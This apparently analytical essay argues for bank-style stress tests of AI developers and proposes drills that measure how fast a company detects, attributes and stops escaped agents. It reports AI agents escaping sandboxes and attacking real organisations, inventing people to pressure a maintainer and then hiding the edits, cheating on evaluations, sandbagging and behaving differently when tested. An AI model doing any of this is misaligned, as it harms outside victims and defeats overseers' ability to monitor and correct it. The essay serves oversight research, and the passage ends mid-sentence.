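AISI switches a model's safeguards off to see what it can do. This requires the developer's cooperation, so a developer can refuse. The GAO left the safeguards on to see what a member of the public could get. It needed only an account, so a developer would struggle to stop this kind of test unless it recognised the investigators. But the GAO couldn't use this method to test a model that a company is still using only internally, and it has no power to do more than report what it finds.

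### Laws that require access

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand access to a model, evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. But the Act doesn't commit the Commission to a testing schedule, so a developer might go years without an evaluation, whereas a large American bank knows that its stress-test result will be published every June.

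Illinois has passed a law on audits. An auditor typically compares a company's conduct with a written standard, which for AI developers is often the company's own safety framework. Such an audit can catch a developer that skipped a promised evaluation, but is much less likely to catch one that ran the evaluation and made it too easy.

Australia's plans would go further if they become law. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation of their models. The companies would also have to have security controls, manage serious risks and report incidents quickly. There would be a new regulator and "significant penalties" for companies that did not comply. The government also released the recommendations of a review that day into how OpenAI's agents had got into an Australian government health website.

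According to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), there is still no draft law or start date, and the government hasn't yet defined a frontier AI company or explained what an independent evaluation would involve. If the developer can choose and pay the evaluator, the arrangement will look more like a credit rating than a supervisory stress test. The companies would have to publish their safety frameworks, but the announcement includes no commitment to publish the evaluation results.

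### The current schemes beside the 2009 test

Among the AI schemes already in operation, only the developers' own tests have all five parts of a bank stress test, and the developers supply every part themselves. AISI, CAISI and the GAO can each provide a scenario, data and an estimate. The EU has the power to obtain those three parts and to impose a consequence, but it has no fixed pass mark. Australia has announced compulsory access and penalties, and has deferred the rest.

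| Scheme | Scenario | Data | Estimate | Pass mark | Consequence | Results by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank test, 2009 | Supervisors | Banks, at supervisors' demand | Banks, with supervisors' corrections | Supervisors | Raise capital within six months | Yes, all 19 firms at once |
| Developers' own tests | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer decides | Yes, in system cards |
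| UK AISI | AISI | Developer, voluntarily | AISI | None | None | Often, at AISI's choice |
| CAISI agreements | CAISI | Developer, voluntarily | CAISI | None public | None | Few |
| US order of June 2026 | Agencies, classified | Developer, voluntarily | Agencies, classified | None; the threshold only selects models | None in the order | No duty to publish |
| GAO covert tests | GAO | Ordinary user accounts | GAO | None | None | Platforms named, detailed findings anonymous |
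| EU AI Act | Commission | Developer, by law | Commission or its experts | No fixed number | Fines and other measures | No regular publication |
| Australian plan | Undecided | Developer, by law | Independent evaluator | Undecided | Penalties for non-compliance | Undecided |

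## Can an AI evaluation measure what a bank stress test measures?

A bank stress test produces a capital ratio, which supervisors compare with a legal minimum. The result of an AI evaluation, such as "12 of 12 runs", is just as precise, but it only describes what the AI model did in the test. To estimate the damage the model might do in the world, a tester needs an equivalent of the loss models used in bank stress tests, and nobody has a good one.

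| | Bank stress test | Evaluation of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Capital ratio | Tasks solved, attacks completed or requests refused |
| Unit of harm | Dollars | None agreed |
| Minimum | 4.5%, set by regulators | Set by each developer, often in words |
| Past record | Loan losses in many recessions | A few years of incidents, none of them catastrophic |
| Step from conditions to harm | Mostly statistics on past losses | Mostly expert judgement |

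### From a test score to harm

Loan losses and capital are both amounts of money, so a supervisor can subtract one from the other. AI harms have no common unit. The harm from a cyber attack can be measured in dollars and the harm from a biological weapon in deaths, but it is unclear how to measure the harm from a model that escapes its developer's control. Testers seldom grade severity even within one kind of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveyed 210 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those included a principled reason for the levels. A test that only sorts answers into "harmful" and "harmless" counts an insult and a working bomb recipe equally.

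*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for a model's capabilities, which are only the source of the risk. It proposes estimating the harm itself, one scenario at a time, from the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt causes.

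To take invented numbers, suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt 10 attacks a year. An attack has three steps, which succeed 50%, 40% and 25% of the time, and a successful attack costs the victim $2m. The expected damage is:

100 × 10 × (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25) × $2m = $100m a year

A new AI model then raises the chance of completing the last step to 50% and lets each group make 20 attempts. This increases expected damage by $300m, to $400m.

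The weak point is the source of the 50%. A bank supervisor would estimate such a figure from past cases, but Murray and colleagues say there is very little data on harm that AI has caused, so they ask experts instead. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes an earlier study of this kind, in which cybersecurity specialists looked at increasingly difficult tasks that a model could solve, then estimated how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete a given step.

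Errors in these estimates multiply. If each of the four factors in the example could be half or double the experts' figure, the true damage could be anywhere from $25m to $6.4bn a year. Murray and colleagues therefore report a range of outcomes. They also acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risk when a few enormous disasters account for most of the harm, which is what worries people most about AI. Because experts can only judge very specific scenarios, the method does not produce a figure for a model's total risk.

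Their best argument for using numbers anyway is that numbers can be shown to be wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in cyber damage and damage stays flat, its builders have to revise it. This check works for common crimes such as ransomware, but it helps much less with a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Elicitation

Before anyone can estimate harm, the test score has to be accurate. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, for example with better prompts, more tools or more attempts. Although a success shows that the model can do the task, a model may fail only because the tester stopped too early.

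Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a certain network on each attempt. A tester who tries ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no success at all:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A criminal who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of getting in at least once. AISI called its December results a floor because a criminal with the same model as the tester is willing to try more times.

A bank's projected loss can be too high or too low, so some of the errors may cancel out across 32 banks. Under-elicitation pushes every AI test result in the same direction, because it always understates what a model can do. Murray and colleagues expect that if they included it explicitly, it would outweigh every other uncertainty in their risk models, because all of those models rely on the same kind of test. They give two causes: too little effort by the tester, and sandbagging, in which an AI model deliberately does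 worse than it could.

### Training to the test

Other errors make a model look better than it is. Developers train models on large amounts of internet text, including many published test questions and their answers. A model can then score well by remembering the answers, whether or not its developer intended this.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, was for a time the best-known test of coding ability. OpenAI published an audit in February 2026 and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure. Frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. So a model that scored above about 84% must have passed some of the faulty checks, either by luck or because it had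 seen the answer the checks expected. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September.

A company might also do this on purpose. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) gives a company working to exploit a benchmark as an example of a threat to that benchmark. The easiest way to exploit a safety test would be to train the model to refuse the known questions. The model might still answer the same requests when they are worded differently. Banks that prepared for a known scenario at least had to buy a hedge or change their loans.

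The obvious remedy is to keep the questions secret. The National Institute of Standards and Technology started a testbed in July 2026 that uses sequestered data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. But secrecy is hard to maintain. Most frontier models run only on computers that the developer controls or rents, so the questions pass through the developer's systems the first time anyone uses them.

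### Models that recognise a test

Keeping questions secret doesn't help if the model can tell from the look of a task that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported in September 2025 that a model's written reasoning showed this awareness 2% of the time before further training and 20.6% after. They also found that awareness made the model less likely to break rules covertly, so the tests probably made it look better behaved than it was.

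Newer models are better at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which came from tests. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

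This measures whether a model can identify a test when asked, not whether it considers the possibility unprompted. On unprompted recognition, Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. These figures are minimums, since a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

The evidence on what models do with this knowledge is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on it are separate abilities. These results could be consistent with Apollo's if awareness matters in some models and situations and not in others. But a tester would need to know whether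 it matters for the model at hand before relying on a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment (whether its aims match its developer's) because the model mentioned being tested too often.

A model can also behave worse because it believes that a task is a test. In 2026 Anthropic found that three of its models had got out of a badly configured test environment and into the systems of real organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, so at first they took these systems for part of the exercise. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports how they responded as evidence mounted that the systems were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be a real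 attack, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. Only the newest model, an internal prototype, stopped. So a tester can't correct for a model's belief that it is being tested by assuming that every result is too favourable.

### Firms that game a test, and models that react to one

Bank stress tests cover assets, such as mortgages, that don't behave differently because the Federal Reserve is watching. Only the people at the bank can react to the test, and supervisors can question them, fine them or block the bank's dividends. In an AI evaluation, developers can react to the test too, but the model may also behave differently because it is being tested.

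If a developer trains a model on test questions, a regulator can inspect the training data, change the questions and punish the developer. These measures don't stop a model from noticing that the company in its task has an invented name and no customers, which can reveal that the task is a test. The developer may not have intended this and may be as badly misled as the regulator, so threatening a fine does little unless the developer knows how to fix the problem.

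A careless rule could make it even harder to tell whether a model has detected that it is being tested. If regulators penalised developers whenever a model mentioned being tested, the easiest response would be to train the model not to mention it, even though the model might still detect the test. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, praised OpenAI for avoiding a similar mistake by not training against its models' private reasoning.

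Better remedies require more access to the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. An outsider who can only send the model messages cannot make that adjustment.

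Evaluation awareness also makes improved results hard to interpret. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured that it had caught this behaviour. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to evade detection. A rising capital ratio can also mislead, but a bank supervisor would seldom treat the rise itself as a bad sign.

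### Worn-out tests

METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and got three different results, depending on how it counted cases in which the model cheated. The model had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

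| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

At 2,000 working hours a year, 11,400 hours is almost six years. The range is wide because METR had no data on several of the longest tasks once it excluded the attempts in which the model cheated, and those tasks matter most for a model this capable. As models improve, fewer tasks in a fixed set are hard enough to tell them apart, so how evaluators handle each remaining task affects the result more.

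METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not capable enough to fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had given it. That conclusion may well have been right, but an independent tester had to rely on the developer's own figures to reach it.

A recession scenario remains useful after its first use, unlike AISI's Zero Energy, because it is not a puzzle. Banks can prepare for 10% unemployment, but a bank full of risky loans will still lose money in that scenario.

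### What 122 runs can show about rare failures

Besides getting a correct result from one run, a tester has to work out how many runs it needs. AISI's experience in July 2026 illustrates this problem.

AISI was using seven models to compare two simulated networks. It gave the models open internet access, as a human attacker would have, and had the developers' cyber filters switched off. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the team found that an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into approving it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no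 resulting harm.

Agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8%, but the models differed greatly. AISI traced one of those runs to GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves nine for Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

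None of these percentages is a good estimate of how often the models would misbehave elsewhere. Some prompts contained a mistake that made the task look impossible by legitimate means, and AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI also doesn't know how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. The runs were not independent either, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used, so the nine bad runs are weaker evidence than nine independent ones would be.

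The zero in the table is even easier to over-read. Suppose a tester runs a model 300 times, the runs really are independent, and nothing goes wrong. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean record would still be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If no test run fails, the highest failure rate that can't be ruled out at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of runs. That is just under 1% for 300 runs, and nearly 7% for the five models, which had 44 clean runs between them.

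A 1% failure rate would be tolerable in a system that someone uses 50 times, but it means 10,000 failures a day in one that runs a million times a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million clean runs. At $168 each, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, they would cost about $500m. More runs can also do harm if the agents have access to the real internet. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident and resumed most evaluation activity only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

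Anthropic reviewed a much larger sample, 141,006 of its past cyber evaluation runs, and found the three break-ins described above, or about one in 47,000. A tester who checked 300 of those runs at random would have had a more than 99% chance of missing all three. But the rate is weak evidence of how the models behave when they have the opportunity, because a model could get out only where someone had misconfigured the environment, and presumably most of the runs were properly sealed.

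Whether a rate counts as low also depends on the period. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that harm can be very unlikely in any one interaction but likely over a year of use by many people. If each conversation has a one in ten million chance of causing serious harm, the chance of at least one case in 30 million conversations is about 95%. The paper adds that a regulator can choose to use the upper or lower end of the uncertainty range. After 300 clean runs, that range is zero to 1%, so the choice could decide whether the model passes.

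Other industries also have failure rates they cannot test directly. Murray and colleagues cite the American rule that catastrophic failures in an aircraft must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. No manufacturer can test an aircraft for that long, so engineers calculate the rate from the known failure rates of its parts. They cannot do the same for an AI model, because it has no parts with known failure rates.

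Bank supervisors don't need to know how often severe recessions happen, because they assume one in the test and estimate how it would affect the banks. AI testers can take the same approach to misuse by assuming that criminals have the model and testing what it can help them do. This is harder for a model's own misconduct, because the testers are trying to find out whether the misconduct happens.

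### Is the bank standard too high?

Someone who favours stress tests for AI could reply that banks never met this standard either. OFHEO's model badly underestimated mortgage defaults, and the Federal Reserve's scenarios are not forecasts. A common test could still show which developer is weakest and whose controls don't work, even if nobody can convert the results into dollars or deaths. In the Microsoft series to which Judge contributed, the editors similarly say that bank stress tests may serve more to produce insight about risk than to trigger enforcement. That description fits the Bank of England's exploratory scenarios better than the Federal Reserve's test, which directly sets capital requirements.

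The reply works best for controls, because a single failure can prove that a safeguard is weak without a loss model. AISI's July runs showed that its own monitoring was inadequate, since its staff learned of the attack from general security software after data had begun to leave. Citigroup also failed its 2014 stress test because of weak controls, not its capital ratio.

AI evaluations rank models fairly well when the gap is large and different tests agree. Irregular found GPT-6 Astra ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on all three of its task sets. On one of them, CyScenarioBench, the success rate was 59% for Astra and 27% for Sol. Only an unusual flaw would produce the same order on all three.

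Smaller gaps between different companies' models are much less reliable, partly because an identical test may not be fair to every model. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen to suit one model could do little better than chance on another, and that a fixed set of questions could lower a model's score by up to 0.08. The best Anthropic and OpenAI models in their study were only 0.06 apart. Li and colleagues therefore chose the best questions for each model separately. An authority that wanted a fair comparison might also have to give each developer a slightly different test and defend the differences.

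Choong, Greene and colleagues say in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) that it is still an open question how similar two test scenarios must be for a valid comparison. Governments have only begun to agree on methods. The international network of AI testing institutes finished its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

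The uncertainty in bank models does not justify setting a minimum score for AI evaluations, because economists can measure how wrong the bank models were. Frame and colleagues could check OFHEO's model against real defaults and build a better one. Nobody can check an AI evaluation against a catastrophe that has not happened, so an authority that required a score of 80 instead of 70 could not say how much safety the extra ten points added.

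A bank stress test can also be useful when supervisors are wrong about the cause of a loss. A bank that raises $5bn because of its credit card loans can use the money to absorb losses on property, or on something the scenario left out. An AI developer that blocks one way around its safeguards usually gains much less protection against the next one.

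## What would a stress test of an AI developer consist of?

An AI developer's closest equivalent to a bank's capital is its ability to detect and stop a misbehaving system, which helps whatever caused the misbehavior. Some people who want to borrow from bank supervision have proposed testing this ability, while others have focused on testing the models.

On the podcast *Pigeon Hour* in 2023, Nathan Barnard, who studied bank stress tests for their lessons about AI, favoured a public body built like a central bank, with technical experts on its staff and some independence from the government. It would exert influence over developers through computing power, because training a leading model takes so much that a developer would struggle to hide it. Barnard also wanted the body to keep the details of its tests secret, so that developers couldn't build models to pass them, as banks had once built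 mortgage securities to get good ratings. He admitted that such a body might not cope if AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly and uncontrollably.

Microsoft's editors drew broader lessons from the eight industries in the series to which Judge contributed. They want testers to define exactly what they are examining, follow a standard procedure and produce results that people can interpret. They also want tests of whole AI systems as well as models. A system includes the tools a model can use and the safeguards around it, so one company could build a safe system and another a dangerous one from the same model. In Microsoft's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Amanda Craig Deckard of the company's Office of Responsible AI discusses how public bodies and companies could work together on evaluating deployments too.

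The most specific proposal comes from a September 2026 *Financial Times* article by Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had offered outside experts permanent desks at his company and nearly full access to its systems. Hughes responded that government supervisors should have those desks, as in large American banks, where resident examiners attend meetings, read internal documents and can make the bank fix the problems they find. The supervisors would also oversee stress tests, in which the company's staff would face a scenario they had not seen before. For example, an AI system might have taken control of a power grid or a payment network, and the staff would have to override it or shut it down.

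The Federal Reserve publishes its stress test scenarios, although it withheld the details of its loss models until 2025. Hughes mistakenly claims that the scenarios are secret and uses this to support the idea of unseen scenarios. His conclusion may still be right, because a developer can prepare for a drill it knows about, while a bank can't change last December's balance sheet after it sees the scenario. If the developer's staff know what will happen and when, the company can put its best engineers on duty that night.

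Hughes accepts that bank supervisors sometimes found risks and did nothing about them, and that examiners can come under pressure from the firms they supervise. He would therefore move lead examiners to a different developer every three years. The OCC's rules allow them up to five years at one bank. He also rejects a proposal in Congress to have developers hire federally approved evaluators, because of what happened to credit ratings. Lina Khan, in *Slippery slop*, similarly asks lawmakers to consider mandatory testing and truly independent supervision, and cites banks as one precedent.

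### Test the model or the company?

A test of the company examines what would happen there if the model did something that tests of the model show it can do or tends to do.

Testing the company avoids some of the measurement problems that make AI evaluations hard to interpret. Measuring how often a model escapes may take millions of runs, and the model may behave differently because it recognises the test. To find out whether the company would catch an escaped model, a tester can arrange an escape, much as bank supervisors assume a recession. The result is the time the company takes to catch the model, in minutes or hours, which can be compared between developers such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

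But a fast response can only help with systems that the company controls, which excludes any copies of a model that people have downloaded. If a model has already told someone how to make a pathogen more dangerous, cutting off that person's account an hour later achieves very little. Staff can also recognise a drill, and so might any AI models that the company uses to monitor its agents.

So an authority would still need to test models, partly to decide how severe the company's test should be. If evaluations show that the newest model can break into a well-defended network in a day, the company should have to stop such an attack in much less time. The model's results would help set the severity of the test, as the assumed path of unemployment does in a bank stress test, and the company would pass or fail based on its response.

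### Cyber stress tests of banks

The closest precedent is the European Central Bank's 2024 test, which examined how 109 banks would respond to a cyber attack rather than how much capital they had. In the scenario, the attack got past all the banks' defences and damaged the databases of their core systems. The banks had to show how they would activate their crisis plans, tell customers and authorities, keep essential services going and restore their data from backups.

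Most of the banks did this by answering a questionnaire and sending in documents. The European Central Bank asked 28 of them to actually recover their systems as well, and supervisors visited them to check. The difference matters for AI because a developer can write an excellent shutdown plan and find out only in an emergency that it doesn't work.

The Bank of England's 2022 test used a scenario in which retail payments data was corrupted. The Bank normally expected firms to be able to complete important payments by the end of the day they were due, but it recognised that a firm with corrupted data could do more harm by restarting too early than by missing the deadline, since it might pass the bad data on to others. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by restarting its agents before it knows how they got out.

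Neither authority published results for named banks. The European Central Bank gave each bank its own feedback and told the public only that banks had plans in place but needed to improve them. The Bank of England published general findings. Both had a decent reason, because revealing which banks take longest to recover could help criminals choose targets. But the public could not compare banks, and a bank that did badly faced pressure only from its supervisor.

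Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, thinks people need to understand and control powerful AI systems before turning to regulation (Harding, 2026, *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*). The cyber tests fit that order quite well, since they were meant mainly for learning and had no capital requirement attached. A developer stress test could begin the same way, with a trial round whose results have no consequences, before anyone has to justify a pass mark.

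### An illustrative test: agents attack an outside firm

The test below is only an illustration. Apart from the comparisons with real tests, the numbers are invented.

A developer has 1,000 AI agents practising cyber attacks in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment. A few of them escape and attack a software company that is not part of the exercise. The developer's staff have to notice the attack, work out that their own agents are responsible, and stop them.

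In reality the software company is a copy of an ordinary corporate network, which the authority owns and runs on its own machines. The authority's engineers have opened the hole in the sandbox and made sure that it leads only to this network. The agents run on the developer's newest model, with its safeguards off and instructions to attack. The model may well suspect a test, but this matters less than usual because nobody is measuring whether it would choose to attack. The people on duty don't know about the drill, though one senior executive does. The authority also has its own way to cut the connection, which seems essential after AISI's agents attacked a real open-source project during an evaluation.

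**Data.** Before the drills, the developer gives the authority:

- a list of all its running agents, with the model behind each one and the systems it can reach
- logs of the agents' commands and network traffic, stored where the agents cannot change them
- the passwords and other credentials that agents can use
- the names of the people who can order a shutdown, and the hours when they are on duty

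The Irish banks showed the risk of accepting a firm's data without checking it. The authority could compare the developer's list of agents with usage records from the data centres, a check that makes modest use of Barnard's point that computing power is hard to hide. If the records show 1,000 agents and the developer has listed 800, the authority has found a discrepancy before the first drill.

**Measures and limits.** The clock starts when an agent first connects to something outside the sandbox.

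| Stage | What counts as finished | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Someone at the company acts on an alert | 30 minutes |
| Attribute | The company knows which of its agents are responsible | Another 60 minutes |
| Stop | Every agent involved has halted and its credentials no longer work | Another 30 minutes |

The two-hour total is a guess, but an authority could base it on how quickly models can do harm. GPT-6.2 Astra once got through AISI's Zero Energy network in about five hours, so a company that takes six hours to stop such a model might be too late. The limit would also have to shrink as models get faster. GPT-6.2 Astra was typically almost three times as fast on that network as GPT-6 Astra.

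A company could stop every attack by halting all its agents whenever anything looked odd. It would not do this for long in ordinary business, but it might during a known test week. The authority could therefore spread the drills over several months, mix in harmless but unusual activity, and count how often staff shut down agents that had done nothing wrong.

**Pass mark.** A single drill is weak evidence, because a good team can fail one by chance. Suppose the authority runs 20 drills and, to pass, the company must stop the agents in time in at least 18. If the drills are independent, a company that stops 95% of escapes in time would have about a 92% chance of passing, and one that stops only 70% would have about a 4% chance.

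The 20 drills should differ. Some would take place at weekends. In others the agents would have stolen an employee's password or left instructions outside the company for later agents to find. The authority could devise these variations through reverse stress testing, which Schuermann's paper for the Systemic Risk Centre recommends that bank supervisors use more. The tester starts with a disaster and works backwards to its possible causes. For example, the tester might suppose that nobody at the company can shut the agents down, and find that this could happen if the shutdown command runs on the same servers the agents have taken over.

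A company that stops the agents in only 15 of the 20 drills would get a repair order that names the stage where it was too slow, and it would be retested after the repair. It would have two weeks to submit a plan and two months to carry it out, with a limit on its agents in the meantime. The banks in 2009 had one month to submit a plan and six months to carry it out, but a developer would get less time because it may release a new model within six months.

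The authority would then run 20 new drills with different holes in the sandbox, but it should first check that the company has repaired something. A company that stops only 70% of escapes has a 4% chance of passing one round by luck, and about a 35% chance of passing within a year if it can try again every month without changing anything.

### What happened in July and September 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, which had been taking part in a cyber evaluation, and took steps to contain them.

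OpenAI took about nine days from the start of the attack to attribute it, while the illustrative test allows an hour and a half for detection and attribution together. The attack had been over for a week when OpenAI responded, so the response can't have ended it. The victim told the public that something was wrong four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

METR investigated the incident and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The few agents in the illustration would produce far less activity, so in that respect the real escape should have been easier to spot.

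METR thought the agents had mainly been trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. A drill designed around theft or sabotage might not have included that motive. But the company's staff could have noticed traffic leaving the sandbox without knowing the motive.

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. An automatic shutdown failed, but OpenAI stopped the run. The harm seems to have been much smaller than in July, but the incident shows why Hughes's idea of a manual override is useful. In some of the 20 drills the authority could switch off the automatic shutdown in advance and see whether staff could stop the agents without it. A company that relies on one automatic control would do badly in these drills despite doing well in the others.

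It is easy to design a test around an accident after it has happened. In June 2026 an authority might have focused on power grids, as Hughes suggests, and never simulated agents that cooperate to attack another AI company. But it would not have needed to predict the victim to test whether a developer could detect, attribute and stop an attack. Earlier drills could have shown that OpenAI was slow to connect an outside attack with its own agents, though no one can know whether OpenAI would have fixed the problem in time.

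The two incidents also provide more evidence about OpenAI than about its competitors. OpenAI published a technical report on the July attack, and METR and another outside group, Redwood, published their own. Another developer might have responded faster, or had a similar escape that nobody noticed. Running the same drills at every company would help tell these cases apart.

### Three tiers of publication

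The authority would have to publish enough for outsiders to judge the companies, but withhold what could help an attacker. It could do this by dividing the results into tiers.

| Tier | Contents | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named result | Pass or fail, and any limits now in force | Everyone | The same day for every developer |
| Scores | Drills passed, and the typical time for each stage | Everyone | After the repair deadline |
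| Technical detail | How the agents got out and which alarms missed them | The authority, the developer and cleared reviewers | Restricted while it could help an attacker |

Publishing only the first tier would make small differences look large. A company that stopped the agents in 18 of 20 drills would pass and one that stopped them in 17 would fail, although a difference of one drill could be luck. Publishing the scores too would show how close the two companies were, and the authority should add that 20 drills are too few to rank them.

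Holding back the scores until the repair deadline gives the company time to fix the problem. The deadline needs to be firm, or a company could keep its scores secret by never finishing the repair.

Some of the technical detail should also go to the other developers. If the agents escaped through a flaw in widely used software, their sandboxes may have the same flaw. Bank supervisors rarely have this reason to share findings, because knowing about one bank's bad loans doesn't help its competitors avoid an immediate loss.

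Judge's argument about the 2009 backstop also applies here. If hospitals and government offices depend on a developer's agents, an authority that can only shut off all of those agents will be reluctant to announce that the developer failed. It would be much more willing to publish a failure if it had already limited the riskiest agents and could let the rest continue.

### How often to test

Schuermann suggests annual tests for the largest banks and a test every other year for the next tier. A loan book changes slowly enough for this schedule to work reasonably well, but an AI developer tested in January might be running a different model by April, with more agents and new tools.

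Tests of the company's response could follow a regular schedule, such as 20 drills each quarter. Introducing a new model, giving an existing model access to the internet, or sharply increasing the number of agents would each trigger a model test. Silicon Valley Bank outgrew the rules for its size category before it ever took a stress test, which is a good reason to use triggers that respond to growth within weeks.

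A quarterly schedule would be a lot of work. With five developers it means:

5 developers × 20 drills × 4 quarters = 400 drills a year

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, so the authority would struggle to build a new network for every drill. It could probably reuse one network for longer than AISI can, because the drill tests the company's staff rather than the model's ability to solve a puzzle. If staff get better at stopping agents through practice, the test has made the company safer. But they might learn to recognise the authority's network rather than an attack, so the authority would have to keep changing how the network looks and how an agent can get out of the sandbox.

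The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway. The requirement's force would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up. The paper adds that with only about five frontier developers, a government tester might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

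An authority could reverse the default, so that a developer's existing limits stay in place until the test is finished. A late test would then delay the developer instead of weakening the requirement. That would be unfair if the authority were slow for no good reason, so the developer would need a way to complain, and the authority would need enough staff to finish most tests on time.

### What could replace capital?

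A bank that fails its test can hold more capital. An AI developer could similarly set money aside or buy insurance, which would make sense for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, where the victim's costs are limited, but less sense for a catastrophe. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* points out that insurance, bonds and capital requirements all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards. It proposes licensing, independent tests before deployment and the legal power to halt an activity.

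The US government already limited deployment in June, through export controls on Anthropic's models. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) adds that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release, and that the government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. So a government can impose such a limit quickly, and a developer can survive it. A stress test would improve on what happened in June mainly because the developer would know in advance what would trigger the limit and what would end it.

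Limits on deployment would not have prevented the July attack, however, because those agents were in an internal evaluation. The September agent was in a training run. A remedy for such failures has to cover what a company does before deployment.

A pause in training would do that, but it is a blunt remedy. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518bn to computing over the coming decade and can't cancel about 80% of it. Spread evenly, the part it can't cancel comes to roughly $800m a week. A pause would cost a developer less than the full amount, because it could use some of the idle computers to serve customers. An authority would probably still hesitate to impose a pause on a company that had missed the pass mark by one drill, and the company would have good reason to fight it.

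A smaller remedy would be to limit the number of agents a company can run with access to outside networks, according to how quickly it can stop them. This would work a little like the stress capital buffer. To take invented numbers again, suppose an escaped agent attacks one outside system every ten hours. If 1,000 agents escape and the company takes two hours to stop them, they attack:

1,000 agents × 0.1 attacks an hour × 2 hours = 200 systems

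If the authority will accept no more than 100, the company can run:

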